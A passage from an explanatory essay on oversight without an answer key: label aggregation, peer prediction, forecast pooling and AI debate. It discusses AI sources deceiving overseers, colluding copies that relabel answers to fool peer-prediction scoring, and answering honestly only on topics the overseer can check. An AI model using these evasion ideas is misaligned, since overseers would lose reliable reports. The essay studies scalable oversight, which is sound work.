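3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of every option on every question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with these probabilities in place of the provisional answers, until the numbers settle.

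The first round estimates the accuracies of sources A, B and C at 82%, 80% and 74%. These are all too high because each source's own answers count toward the majority it is scored against. The second round gives 78%, 75% and 67%, and later rounds of the procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", approach the true values of 80%, 70% and 60%.

The method is only guaranteed to find a local optimum, as Jaffe and colleagues point out, so the starting point matters. If the overseer started from the minority's answers, the method would approach the mirror solution. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine the labels that two language models gave to programmers' comments about AI. The researchers started it from 400 human-labelled examples and set it to favour solutions in which the models were accurate.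 This extra information was essential because agreement between only two sources can't determine the accuracy of either.

### When the sources share errors

All of these estimates assume that the sources make errors independently. Suppose A and B are copies of a model with 70% accuracy, and C is an independent source that is also 70% accurate. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with C 58% of the time. The equations then give A and B an accuracy of 100% and C an accuracy of 58%. A weighted vote based on these estimates would always follow the copies.

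Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that if a method assumes that judges err independently, adding judges may not eliminate its mistakes, even if every judge does better than chance. The following example has the structure of their proof. When the correct answer is no, 35% of the judges say yes. When the correct answer is yes, 90% of them say yes in four cases out of five, and only 10% say yes in the fifth. A method that assumes independence treats a 90% vote for no as overwhelming evidence for no, but that vote occurs only when the answer is yes. If half of the correct answers are yes, the method is wrong on 10% of all questions, however many judges vote. A method that accounted for how the judges' errors were related would make no mistakes.

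Balasubramanian and colleagues extend the Dawid-Skene approach with a model from the physics of magnets, which gives each pair of judges a tendency to vote together. This tendency can depend on the correct answer. They tested it with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and estimated everything from unlabelled votes.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Model of shared errors |
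|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These are large gains for a method without an answer key. But the method can only separate shared errors from shared knowledge if the two produce different voting patterns. If every source makes the same mistake, it looks just like a correct answer. On the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, about half of the mistakes were false reports of a contradiction, and the judges' unanimity would make these mistakes look reliable.

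### Rewarding honest reports

Estimating accuracy from agreement also gives sources an incentive to report what they expect others to say instead of what they believe. Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules designed to make honest reporting the best strategy, even though nobody checks the answers.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, introduced the method for product and seller reviews. If a site simply paid reviewers for agreeing with each other, someone who had a bad experience with a highly rated seller would report a good one, because the next reviewer would probably do so too. Miller and colleagues instead use each report to predict another reviewer's report, and score the reviewer by the accuracy of that prediction:

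score = log P(other reviewer's report | this reviewer's report).

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one pleases 45%. A buyer who had a bad experience should think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer had a good one. A reward for agreement would therefore tempt the buyer to lie. Under the scoring rule, an honest negative report leads the site to predict a good report with 54% probability, which matches the buyer's own belief. The expected score is

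0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69.

If the buyer falsely reports a good experience, the site predicts another good report with 71% probability, which is too high. The expected score falls to

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75.

Miller and colleagues prove that each reviewer does best by being honest when everyone else is, provided that different experiences lead to different predictions. The site can multiply the scores to make careful reviewing worthwhile and add a constant to keep payments positive.

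The scheme has two weaknesses. The site must know how likely each experience is with each kind of product, and honesty is not the only equilibrium. If everyone always reports a good experience, the outcome given a 71% probability always occurs, so everyone scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. This is also an equilibrium because nobody gains by deviating, although the reports contain no information. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong et al., 2016) shows how to adjust the rule for two possible reports so that honesty scores higher than any other equilibrium.

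#### Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, does not require the organiser to know the probabilities in advance. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score is the sum of two parts:

- an information score, log (actual share for the respondent's answer / average predicted share for that answer)
- a prediction score, Σₖ (actual share of k) × log (respondent's predicted share of k / actual share of k).

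The average in the information score is a geometric mean, and the prediction score is highest when the respondent predicts the actual shares exactly.

The information score rewards answers that are more common than predicted, like the surprisingly popular rule. In the Philadelphia example with 65% voting yes, a no answer earns about +0.42 and a yes answer about −0.16. The prediction score discourages manipulation by added sources that vote yes but predict that nobody else will. Even if they predicted 1% yes votes instead of none, each would lose more than two points. This protects the judge only if the sources try to score well or the overseer excludes those that score badly.

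Kong and Schoenebeck note in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) that the original version needs a very large number of respondents. It also guarantees only that honesty earns at least as high a reward as other equilibria, so respondents may have no reason to prefer honesty. Later versions work with small groups.

### Peer prediction for language models

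*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models that write long answers. A third model, which may be much weaker than the sources, makes the predictions. The paper calls this model the expert, but "predictor" describes it better.

To score a source, the software chooses another source as the target. The predictor sees three earlier questions with both sources' answers, and then a new question with the source's answer. The software measures the probability that the predictor assigns to the exact text of the target's answer, and then repeats the measurement without showing the predictor any of the source's answers. The score is

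log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

For example, suppose the predictor gives the target's answer a probability of 40% without seeing the source's answer. If the source's answer raises this to 70%, the source scores ln(0.7/0.4) = +0.56. If it lowers the probability to 20%, the source scores ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69. An answer that makes no difference scores zero. The source's total score is the sum over all targets and predictors.

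Qiu and colleagues explain the intuition in slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, with a problem from a 1982 American college admissions test. Test-takers had to say how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, but three is tempting, and even the test's writers got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that many others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to predict that others will say four. Better-informed sources should therefore be more useful to a predictor trying to anticipate the other sources' answers.

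#### The theorems

The theorems assume that each source has a private answer, which it can report unchanged or alter. A source is honest if it reports its private answer, even if that answer is wrong.

The first theorem assumes that all sources and predictors have the same prior beliefs about how the private answers are related, that the sources try to maximise their scores, and that the predictors are rewarded for accurate probabilities. Under these assumptions, honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

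The second theorem allows prior beliefs to differ, provided that everyone's beliefs come from the same population and the differences are bounded. Let n be the number of sources, m the number of predictors and |𝒜| the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how much one source's answer can change the log-probability of another's, and L₀ limits how much two participants' log-probabilities for the same answer can differ. If m and n are both at least

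(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × log ((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ),

then with probability 1 − δ, nobody can expect to gain more than ε by abandoning honesty alone. This theorem applies to a slightly different version of the score, which averages the predictors' probabilities before taking logarithms.

The theorem's guarantee can require very many sources and predictors. With I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a four-option question needs about 1,500 of each. If answers can be any text of up to about a thousand characters, it takes about 1.6 million of each. The bound is a sufficient condition, so smaller groups may work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the groups of four in the main experiments will.

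#### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine, and asked for free-form answers. They used the answer key only to check the results afterwards.

In the training experiment, the sources were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. One copy had instructions to deceive. The predictor was SmolLM-135M, which is about 60 times smaller. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on scores from a conventional judge model, even one with 7 billion parameters.

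A further experiment compared the scores of honest and deceptive copies of the same model, using predictors of various sizes. The researchers also asked each predictor to judge the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Judges did worse than random guessing at identifying honesty when the deceptive models were 5–20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and tended to work better as the gap grew. Results were similar with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

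Qiu and colleagues compare the predictor to a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone learns little from informants, so honest and deceptive informants get similar scores. Their scores differ more when the juror can't solve the case alone and has to rely on them.

Weaker predictors are usually better, but there are exceptions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was among the best predictors tested, while the 3-billion version was among the worst. Across 36 pairings of predictor and source, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing. A single score is therefore weak evidence, and an overseer needs to average over many questions.

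Honest answers can also be wrong. The next table shows the correlation between scores and correctness in a separate test, which used sources with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Conventional judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, correct answers tended to get lower scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but this doesn't explain negative correlations. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by domain, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

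Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible, but it means the method still needs an answer key, though perhaps a short one. The overseer must also assume that the chosen predictor will work on the harder questions.

### Lies that everyone tells in the same way

Agreement rates can't distinguish accurate sources from inverted ones. To see whether peer prediction has the same problem, consider two sources whose private answers to a balanced yes-or-no question are each right with 80% probability, independently. If both report honestly, their answers match 68% of the time. The table gives a source's average score with two kinds of predictor. A trusting predictor always assumes that both sources are honest, and an informed predictor has learned how they actually behave.

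| What the sources do | How often they match | Trusting predictor | Informed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 68% | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| One reverses its answers | 32% | −0.21 | +0.07 |
| One guesses at random | 50% | −0.07 | 0 |
| Both reverse their answers | 68% | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Both always say yes | 100% | +0.31 | 0 |

Two sources that both reverse their answers score exactly as well as two honest ones. The same is true if all the sources apply any other reversible relabelling, such as swapping A with C and B with D on a four-option test. This is consistent with the first theorem, which shows only that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty. With an informed predictor, the average score is the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Reversible relabelling doesn't change this score, but a lie that discards information,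 such as giving the same answer to every question, lowers it.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, for a large class of schemes designed without knowledge of the prior probabilities, honesty can't always pay strictly more than coordinated relabelling. Their mechanism comes as close as possible. It rewards each participant for agreeing with others but penalizes everyone if the group as a whole agrees too much. Honesty then pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except for relabelling, which pays the same. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) likewise describes payments for repeated questions under which only joint relabelling can match honesty.

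Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky because it requires extreme coordination. Their view is reasonable for strangers filling in a survey but less reassuring for copies of one AI model, which might arrive at the same strategy without communicating. An overseer who knows a few correct answers can detect a relabelling that applies to every question, but the sources could answer honestly on topics the overseer can check and reverse their answers on others.

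The table also shows that the predictor's quality matters. If both sources always say yes, a trusting predictor gives each more than four times the honest score. The theorem rules this out by requiring that predictors be rewarded for accurate probabilities, so that they learn when an answer is predictable anyway. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm calculates such rewards, but they did not use them to train the predictors in their experiments. A lone liar is penalized only if the predictor believes it, so the penalty disappears once the predictor has learned that the source always reverses its answers.

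### Shared mistakes and collusion

Peer prediction can also reward honest sources for making the same mistakes. If two copies of a model with 60% accuracy always give the same answer, and yes and no are equally common, each copy scores ln 2 = 0.69 with an informed predictor. This is ten times the score of the two independent sources in the table, which are right 80% of the time. The copies score higher because each copy's answer predicts the other's exactly, even though it is a much weaker guide to the truth.

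If only one source knows the right answer, it may have little reason to share it. On the circle problem, a full explanation of why the answer is four might help a predictor anticipate the common mistake, but if the answer "four" alone doesn't help, "three" could score better.

Qiu and colleagues checked whether their method merely rewarded similarity to an honest majority. It still worked with sources from different model families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive sources. But when they varied the number of deceptive sources among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the results depended on the predictor. With Mistral-7B as the predictor, the scores favoured honesty when one source was deceptive and deception when two or three were. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M, the scores favoured honesty with one or two deceptive sources, and the results were mixed with three. Even then, a source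 would on average have scored higher by being honest while the others kept their answers.

These experiments are a mild test of collusion. Each deceptive source had instructions to give a false but convincing answer, but no instructions to agree on one with the others or to maximise its score. Sources that coordinated on the same false answer would make each other easier to predict.

#### Dropping the assumption of honesty

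The ICLR slides describe earlier attempts to design a method that works with dishonest sources. They start with a simple test of expertise. If Alice can predict Bob's answer better than he can predict hers, she probably knows more. This test fails if Alice and Bob can lie. One possible correction is to reward each of them for predicting the other and for being hard to predict, but a source can exploit this by predicting carefully while answering the question itself at random.

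The next idea was to ask Alice and Bob only for their answers, and have a third party, Carol, turn these answers into predictions. This became the method in the paper. It creates three new problems:

- Carol must be honest and share the others' prior beliefs. Rewarding her for accurate predictions gives her a reason to be honest.
- If Alice knows something that has no connection with what Bob or Carol knows, she gains nothing by revealing it. In a larger and more varied group, she can be less sure that nobody else knows it.
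- Alice, Bob and Carol could collude. A larger and more varied group makes this harder.

The slides describe the answers to the last two problems as closer to heuristics than to robust solutions. Both answers depend on variety, which is scarce among language models. Qiu and colleagues suggest adding people to the group, which would make it more varied and make collusion harder. They leave protection against collusion, and training sources and predictors together, to future work.

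## Combining and correcting forecasts

Forecasters give probabilities, which an overseer can correct in more ways than plain answers. If the events that a forecaster rates at 80% happen only 65% of the time, the overseer can treat its next 80% forecast as 65%. If several forecasters each have part of the evidence, the overseer can combine their forecasts into a probability that none of them stated.

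Forecasting is also a clean test of these corrections because the answers don't exist until the events happen. No source can have memorised them, as the research group Epoch AI points out about ForecastBench, a public test in which people and models answer questions about future events. A source can control the answers only if it can influence the events.

In tests on past events, a model may remember the outcome instead of forecasting it. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models about 208 events from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the events that happened before its training data ended, but on only 44% of the later ones. Douven also pooled the forecasts of five small models and compared them with the pooled forecasts of ten large commercial ones. The small models scored 36% worse, but only 9% worse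 on the 94 events that came after every model's training data, so much of the large models' apparent skill was probably memory.

### Recalibrating one forecaster

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster says p about events that happen with frequency q, the expected score is

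q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for miscalibration, and an overseer who knows q can remove it. The forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true 65% of the time scores 0.2275 + 0.0225 = 0.25 on those events, no better than someone who always says 50%. Replacing the 80% with 65% lowers the score to 0.2275. Tournaments use this score because the penalty is zero when p = q, so a forecaster who believes the probability is q gets the best expected score by saying q.

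The simplest way to recalibrate is to collect a forecaster's past forecasts of about 80% and count how many came true. This takes a long record. If 65 out of 100 came true, the true frequency could easily be anywhere from 56% to 74%. With a shorter record, the overseer can fit one line to all the forecasts together:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds,

where the log-odds of p are log (p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. The number a corrects a lean towards "yes" or "no". An overconfident forecaster needs a b between 0 and 1, and an underconfident one needs a b above 1. A negative b reverses the forecasts. For a forecaster with no lean whose 80% means 65%, b is 0.45, and the overseer should read 95% as 79%.

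Recalibration doesn't add information. If a forecaster assigns 80% to every event, recalibration replaces each forecast with the overall frequency of events, which the overseer could have used without asking the forecaster.

The correction may also differ between subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A single correction fitted to all the questions would miss this bias.

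A forecaster can also exaggerate to offset the correction, as a contractor might when a client discounts estimates. If the correction lowers 96% to 80%, a forecaster trying to make the overseer believe 80% can report 96%. Scoring the reported forecast instead of the corrected one discourages this, but only if the forecaster gives more weight to its score than to the overseer's decision.

### Why a pooled forecast should be bolder

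Three forecasters start from even odds on some event, look at separate evidence, and each say 70%. Their average is 70%, but their evidence together supports a higher figure. Each one's evidence multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are

(7/3)³ = 12.7, or a probability of 93%.

In log-odds, this is the forecasters' average multiplied by three. If all three had read the same report and nothing else, the right answer would be 70%, and the right factor would be one. In general, if a fraction c of each forecaster's evidence is common to all n of them, measured in log-odds, the factor is

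n − (n − 1)c.

| Share of the evidence that all three have in common | Factor | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 93% |
| Half | 2 | 84% |
| All | 1 | 70% |

Forecasters call this adjustment extremising. It addresses the general problem, stated in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, that averages of well-calibrated probabilities are underconfident.

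Multiplying the log-odds pushes a forecast away from 50%, which is right only if the forecasters' prior was 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes the adjustment more precisely as a push away from the prior probability. Suppose a kind of event happens 10% of the time, and three forecasters with independent evidence each say 30%. Each has found evidence that the event is more likely than usual, and together their evidence implies 86%. An overseer who multiplied the log-odds by three without allowing for the prior would get 7%.

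*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains that pooled probabilities also end up too close to 50% because forecasts near either end of the scale can miss by more toward the middle than toward the end. If the right forecast is 95%, a forecaster can overshoot by at most five points but undershoot by far more. For example, two forecasters whose log-odds are too high and too low by the same amount might say 98.8% and 80.9%. Their average probability is 90%, but their average log-odds correspond to 95%. The paper notes that the median avoids this effect and that averaging log-odds arguably does too.

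Much of the evidence for extremising comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) develops a formula with one adjustable factor and tests it on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* cites the earlier paper's finding that extremising gave the best forecasts on a collection of geopolitical questions.

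An overseer with no past questions to fit the factor to could use a theoretical value. Neyman and Roughgarden derived one that is about √3, or 1.73, according to *Extremizing with the logistic model*. It turns a pooled 70% into 81%. *Principled extremizing* found that their method did well on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, but cautions that the theory doesn't clearly apply there. A factor fitted to past questions needs to be tested on later ones, because the best-fitting factor will always do at least as well on the past questions as no adjustment.

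Averaging log-odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the others 25%. Averaging the log-odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Extremising by a factor of 1.73 makes this worse, giving each event 22%, for a total of 66%. The overseer can rescale the figures to fix this, but has to know which events exclude each other.

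### Correcting for shared information

The right factor depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which the overseer usually doesn't know. The course slides *Aggregating Forecasts* suggest checking whether the reports bring different perspectives or all rely on the same evidence. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes learning this from the forecasters by having each one give an estimate and predict the average of everyone else's estimates, much as in the surprisingly popular method.

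One of their experiments asked people to estimate how often a biased coin would land heads. In a simple version, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, but a set of tosses that everyone sees came up heads only 50% of the time. Each person also sees an equally large private set, and the private sets average 70% heads across the crowd. People give the two sets equal weight, so the average estimate is 60%. Adding more people doesn't help, because they all saw the same unlucky tosses. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) makes the general point that bias from shared information doesn't shrink as the crowd grows.

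The predictions reveal the direction of the bias. People know that everyone saw the public tosses, and their best guess about other people's private tosses is their own estimate. Let s be the estimate from the shared evidence, t the average estimate from private evidence, and w the weight that people give their private evidence. The average estimate F and the average prediction G are then

F = (1 − w)s + wt and G = (1 − w)s + wF.

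Subtracting G from F gives F − G = w(t − F), so

t = F + (F − G) / w.

In the example, G is 25% + 30% = 55%, and the formula gives 60% + 5%/0.5 = 70%, which is correct. An overseer who doesn't know w can still add F − G to F, which gives 65%. This correction is cautious because w can't be larger than one, so dividing by w would never make the correction smaller. Palley and Soll call this version minimal pivoting.

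The method assumes that people know which evidence they share and make sensible guesses about the rest. In the coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that minimal pivoting helped most when the coin was nearly fair and less when it nearly always landed on the same side. *Neutral Pivoting* develops a stronger correction for one-off questions, where the overseer has no record of the forecasters' accuracy.

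### Language models as forecasters

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite et al., 2024) made an early comparison between a crowd of language models and a human one. It used 31 yes-or-no questions, on subjects from interest rates to literary prizes, from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Twelve models each answered every question three times within 48 hours of its opening, and the median of all their answers was the crowd's forecast. The human forecast was the median among the tournament's 925 participants.

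The models' median had an average Brier score of 0.20 and the human median 0.19, not a significant difference. But with 31 questions, the study could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08. The models' median also did no better than the best single model, GPT-4, which scored 0.15, although GPT-4's lead over most of the other models could have been luck.

The models leaned towards "yes". Their average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. A negative a in the recalibration formula can correct this lean. For example, subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds turns a forecast of 60% into 48%. But 31 outcomes are too few to show how much to subtract. An overseer could also ask each question in both directions. If a model gives 60%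 to an event happening and 60% to it not happening, the overseer can see the lean immediately and correct the forecast to 50%.

In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 were shown the median human forecast and could revise their own. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's original forecast with the human median did slightly better than the models' own revisions, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

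#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Models have since improved greatly. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of these systems, built by the company Cassi AI, searches for news and combines several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

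Metaculus runs a more direct test by having ten professional forecasters and a group of AI bots answer the same new questions. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.03 against the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 in summer 2026, which is very close to a tie. Four professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate competition, the Metaculus Cup, in August 2026.

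The ForecastBench result is harder to interpret because forecasters are given the market price on its market questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how much the forecasts add beyond the price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price forecasters received, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

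ForecastBench also runs its own models with and without the market price. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50, these models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the comparison with them is fair in that respect, but it mostly measures how well each side improves on a good forecast it already has.

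When an overseer combines forecasts, the market price is the kind of shared information that Palley and Soll try to remove. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. If ten such forecasts are all 70%, they may all be copies of the market price, and extremising their average would then count the market's evidence ten times.

### Whether pooling models helps

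Pooling helps less when the forecasters' errors coincide. If the errors are equally large and average out to zero, averaging the forecasts divides the squared error by the effective number of votes from the section on voting. At the correlation of 0.77 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found among three models, averaging them would remove only about 15% of the squared error. At 0.2, a typical figure for people, it would remove 53%. (Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong together.)

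Adding weak forecasters can also make a pool worse. The team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the Metaculus professionals, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. That score means the full team typically assigned about 11% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. An overseer choosing between more forecasters and better ones should start with the better ones.

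Douven provides the clearest evidence against extremising forecasts from language models without checking them first. He tested several ways of combining forecasts from 15 models without internet access, scoring each method on the 94 events that occurred after the models' training data ended.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 probabilities | 0.313 |
| Neural network trained on older questions | 0.264 |
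| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Weighted sum fitted to older questions | 0.241 |

The plain average scored much worse than forecasting 50% every time, which suggests that the models were confident and wrong about the same events. For the ten large models, averaging log-odds instead of probabilities worsened the score from 0.312 to 0.360, because this method gives more influence to extreme forecasts. Correcting these forecasts required multiplying the averaged log-odds by a factor below one, since a factor above one would probably have worsened the score further.

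Douven fitted the weighted sum by logistic regression on 160 older questions, and it beat every individual model on the new ones. He attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors, since a model's weight depended more on how unusual its errors were than on how accurate it was. But most of the gain may be due to caution, since ignoring all 15 models and forecasting 50% on every question would have achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over the plain average.

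The weighted sum ranked events better than the plain average did. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, it gave the higher rating to the one that happened 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average. The size of the improvement is very uncertain, though, with only 94 events.

### Forecasters worth reversing

Investors sometimes call a person a contrary indicator if their advice is so reliably wrong that doing the opposite makes money. Such a forecaster would be valuable, but would have to know something about the outcome and consistently misuse it, as explained in the section on testing a single source. In a market, anyone else who noticed the pattern could also trade on it, which would tend to move prices until the pattern was no longer profitable.

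*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock's long study of 284 political experts, is the best-known evidence that experts forecast badly. It found that the average expert did little better than chance. This is a reason to ignore an expert's forecasts rather than reverse them, because the reversed forecasts would also be close to chance.

Luck also produces forecasters who look reliably wrong. If a thousand people guess the outcomes of twenty even-odds events, about 21 of them will get five or fewer right. On the next twenty events, those 21 people will get ten right on average. An overseer should therefore use one set of questions to identify forecasters who seem reliably wrong, and another to test whether they still are.

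A bad Brier score isn't enough to justify reversing a forecaster's predictions. Someone who always says 99% or 1%, and is on the right side 60% of the time, scores 0.39. Reversing the forecasts would worsen the score to 0.59, while reading each 99% as 60% and each 1% as 40% would improve it to 0.24. This forecaster has useful information but is far too confident. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, the model Coral scored 0.38, which could reflect the same overconfidence.

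A few models in Douven's data are candidates for reversal. On the original 208 questions, the five small models rated events that happened above events that didn't only 39–45% of the time. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, at 39%, so reversing its forecasts would have given 61%. With this many questions, a guesser would usually score between 42% and 58%, and only Phi-4 falls outside that range. But Phi-4 was the lowest of 15 models, and the lowest of 15 guessers would fall below 42% more often than a single guesser would. The rankings also changed considerably on the newer questions, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th place to sixth.

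The weighted sum gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so the combined forecast went down when one of these models raised its forecast. A model can get a negative weight without being worse than chance. If two models' forecasts are too high for the same kinds of event, and one model's forecasts contain little other information, subtracting them removes the shared error from the other model's forecasts.

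Douven's simplest formula subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a forecast between 27% and 73%. It scored 0.243 on the new questions, almost as well as the weighted sum of all 15 models. On the original questions, Haiku predicted which events would happen slightly better than chance, so reversing its forecasts would have made them worse. Its forecasts were useful as a measure of an error that Gemini Pro may have shared.

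## Setting two sources to argue before a weaker judge

The methods described so far combine answers that sources give separately. In a debate, each source reads the other's arguments and is rewarded for exposing their flaws. The judge doesn't need to know how either source tends to err, as long as the other source can find and explain the errors.

### How a debate works

In most experiments, a debate has five steps:

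1. The experimenter chooses a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and assigns one answer to each debater.
2. Each debater makes an opening argument for its answer.
3. In later rounds, each debater reads the other's arguments and replies.
4. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.
5. The debater who argued for that answer wins, and the other loses.

The reward is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither has a reason to let the other's false claims stand.

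In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a false answer. Experimenters usually assign the answers to see what happens when one debater lies.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who asks where to go on vacation and judges the debate that follows. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The person could never compare every destination, but can easily decide whether two weeks is soon enough. The debate follows a single line of argument because each debater picks the objection it thinks strongest. If both debaters are skilled, the judge can assume the claims they left unchallenged would have survived a challenge.

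The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a liar will usually lose to an honest debater, and a model trained to win debates will learn to be honest. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) casts doubt on a related assumption, that lies are harder to defend than truths. When people were unsure of an answer, language models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. If lies are this easy to defend, the judge has to rely on the opposing debater to refute them.

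### What an ideal debate could settle

Suppose Alice claims there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000. The true number is 168, but the judge can only add, subtract and check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to split her claim in two, so she says 95 of the primes are below 500 and 75 are above. Bob knows there are only 73 above 500 and challenges that half. Alice must split that half in two, and Bob again picks the part where her count is wrong. After about ten splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so the same judge could settle a claim about a range far too large to count through.

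Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Let H be a fast procedure that the judge uses to reach a verdict on question q after reading the debate. Alice can win if

there is a statement x₁ such that for every reply y₁ there is a statement x₂ such that for every reply y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = "Alice is right".

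A judge who hears one statement and no reply can settle only questions whose answers have a proof that is quick to check, the class NP. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy and don't expect real models to reach this limit.

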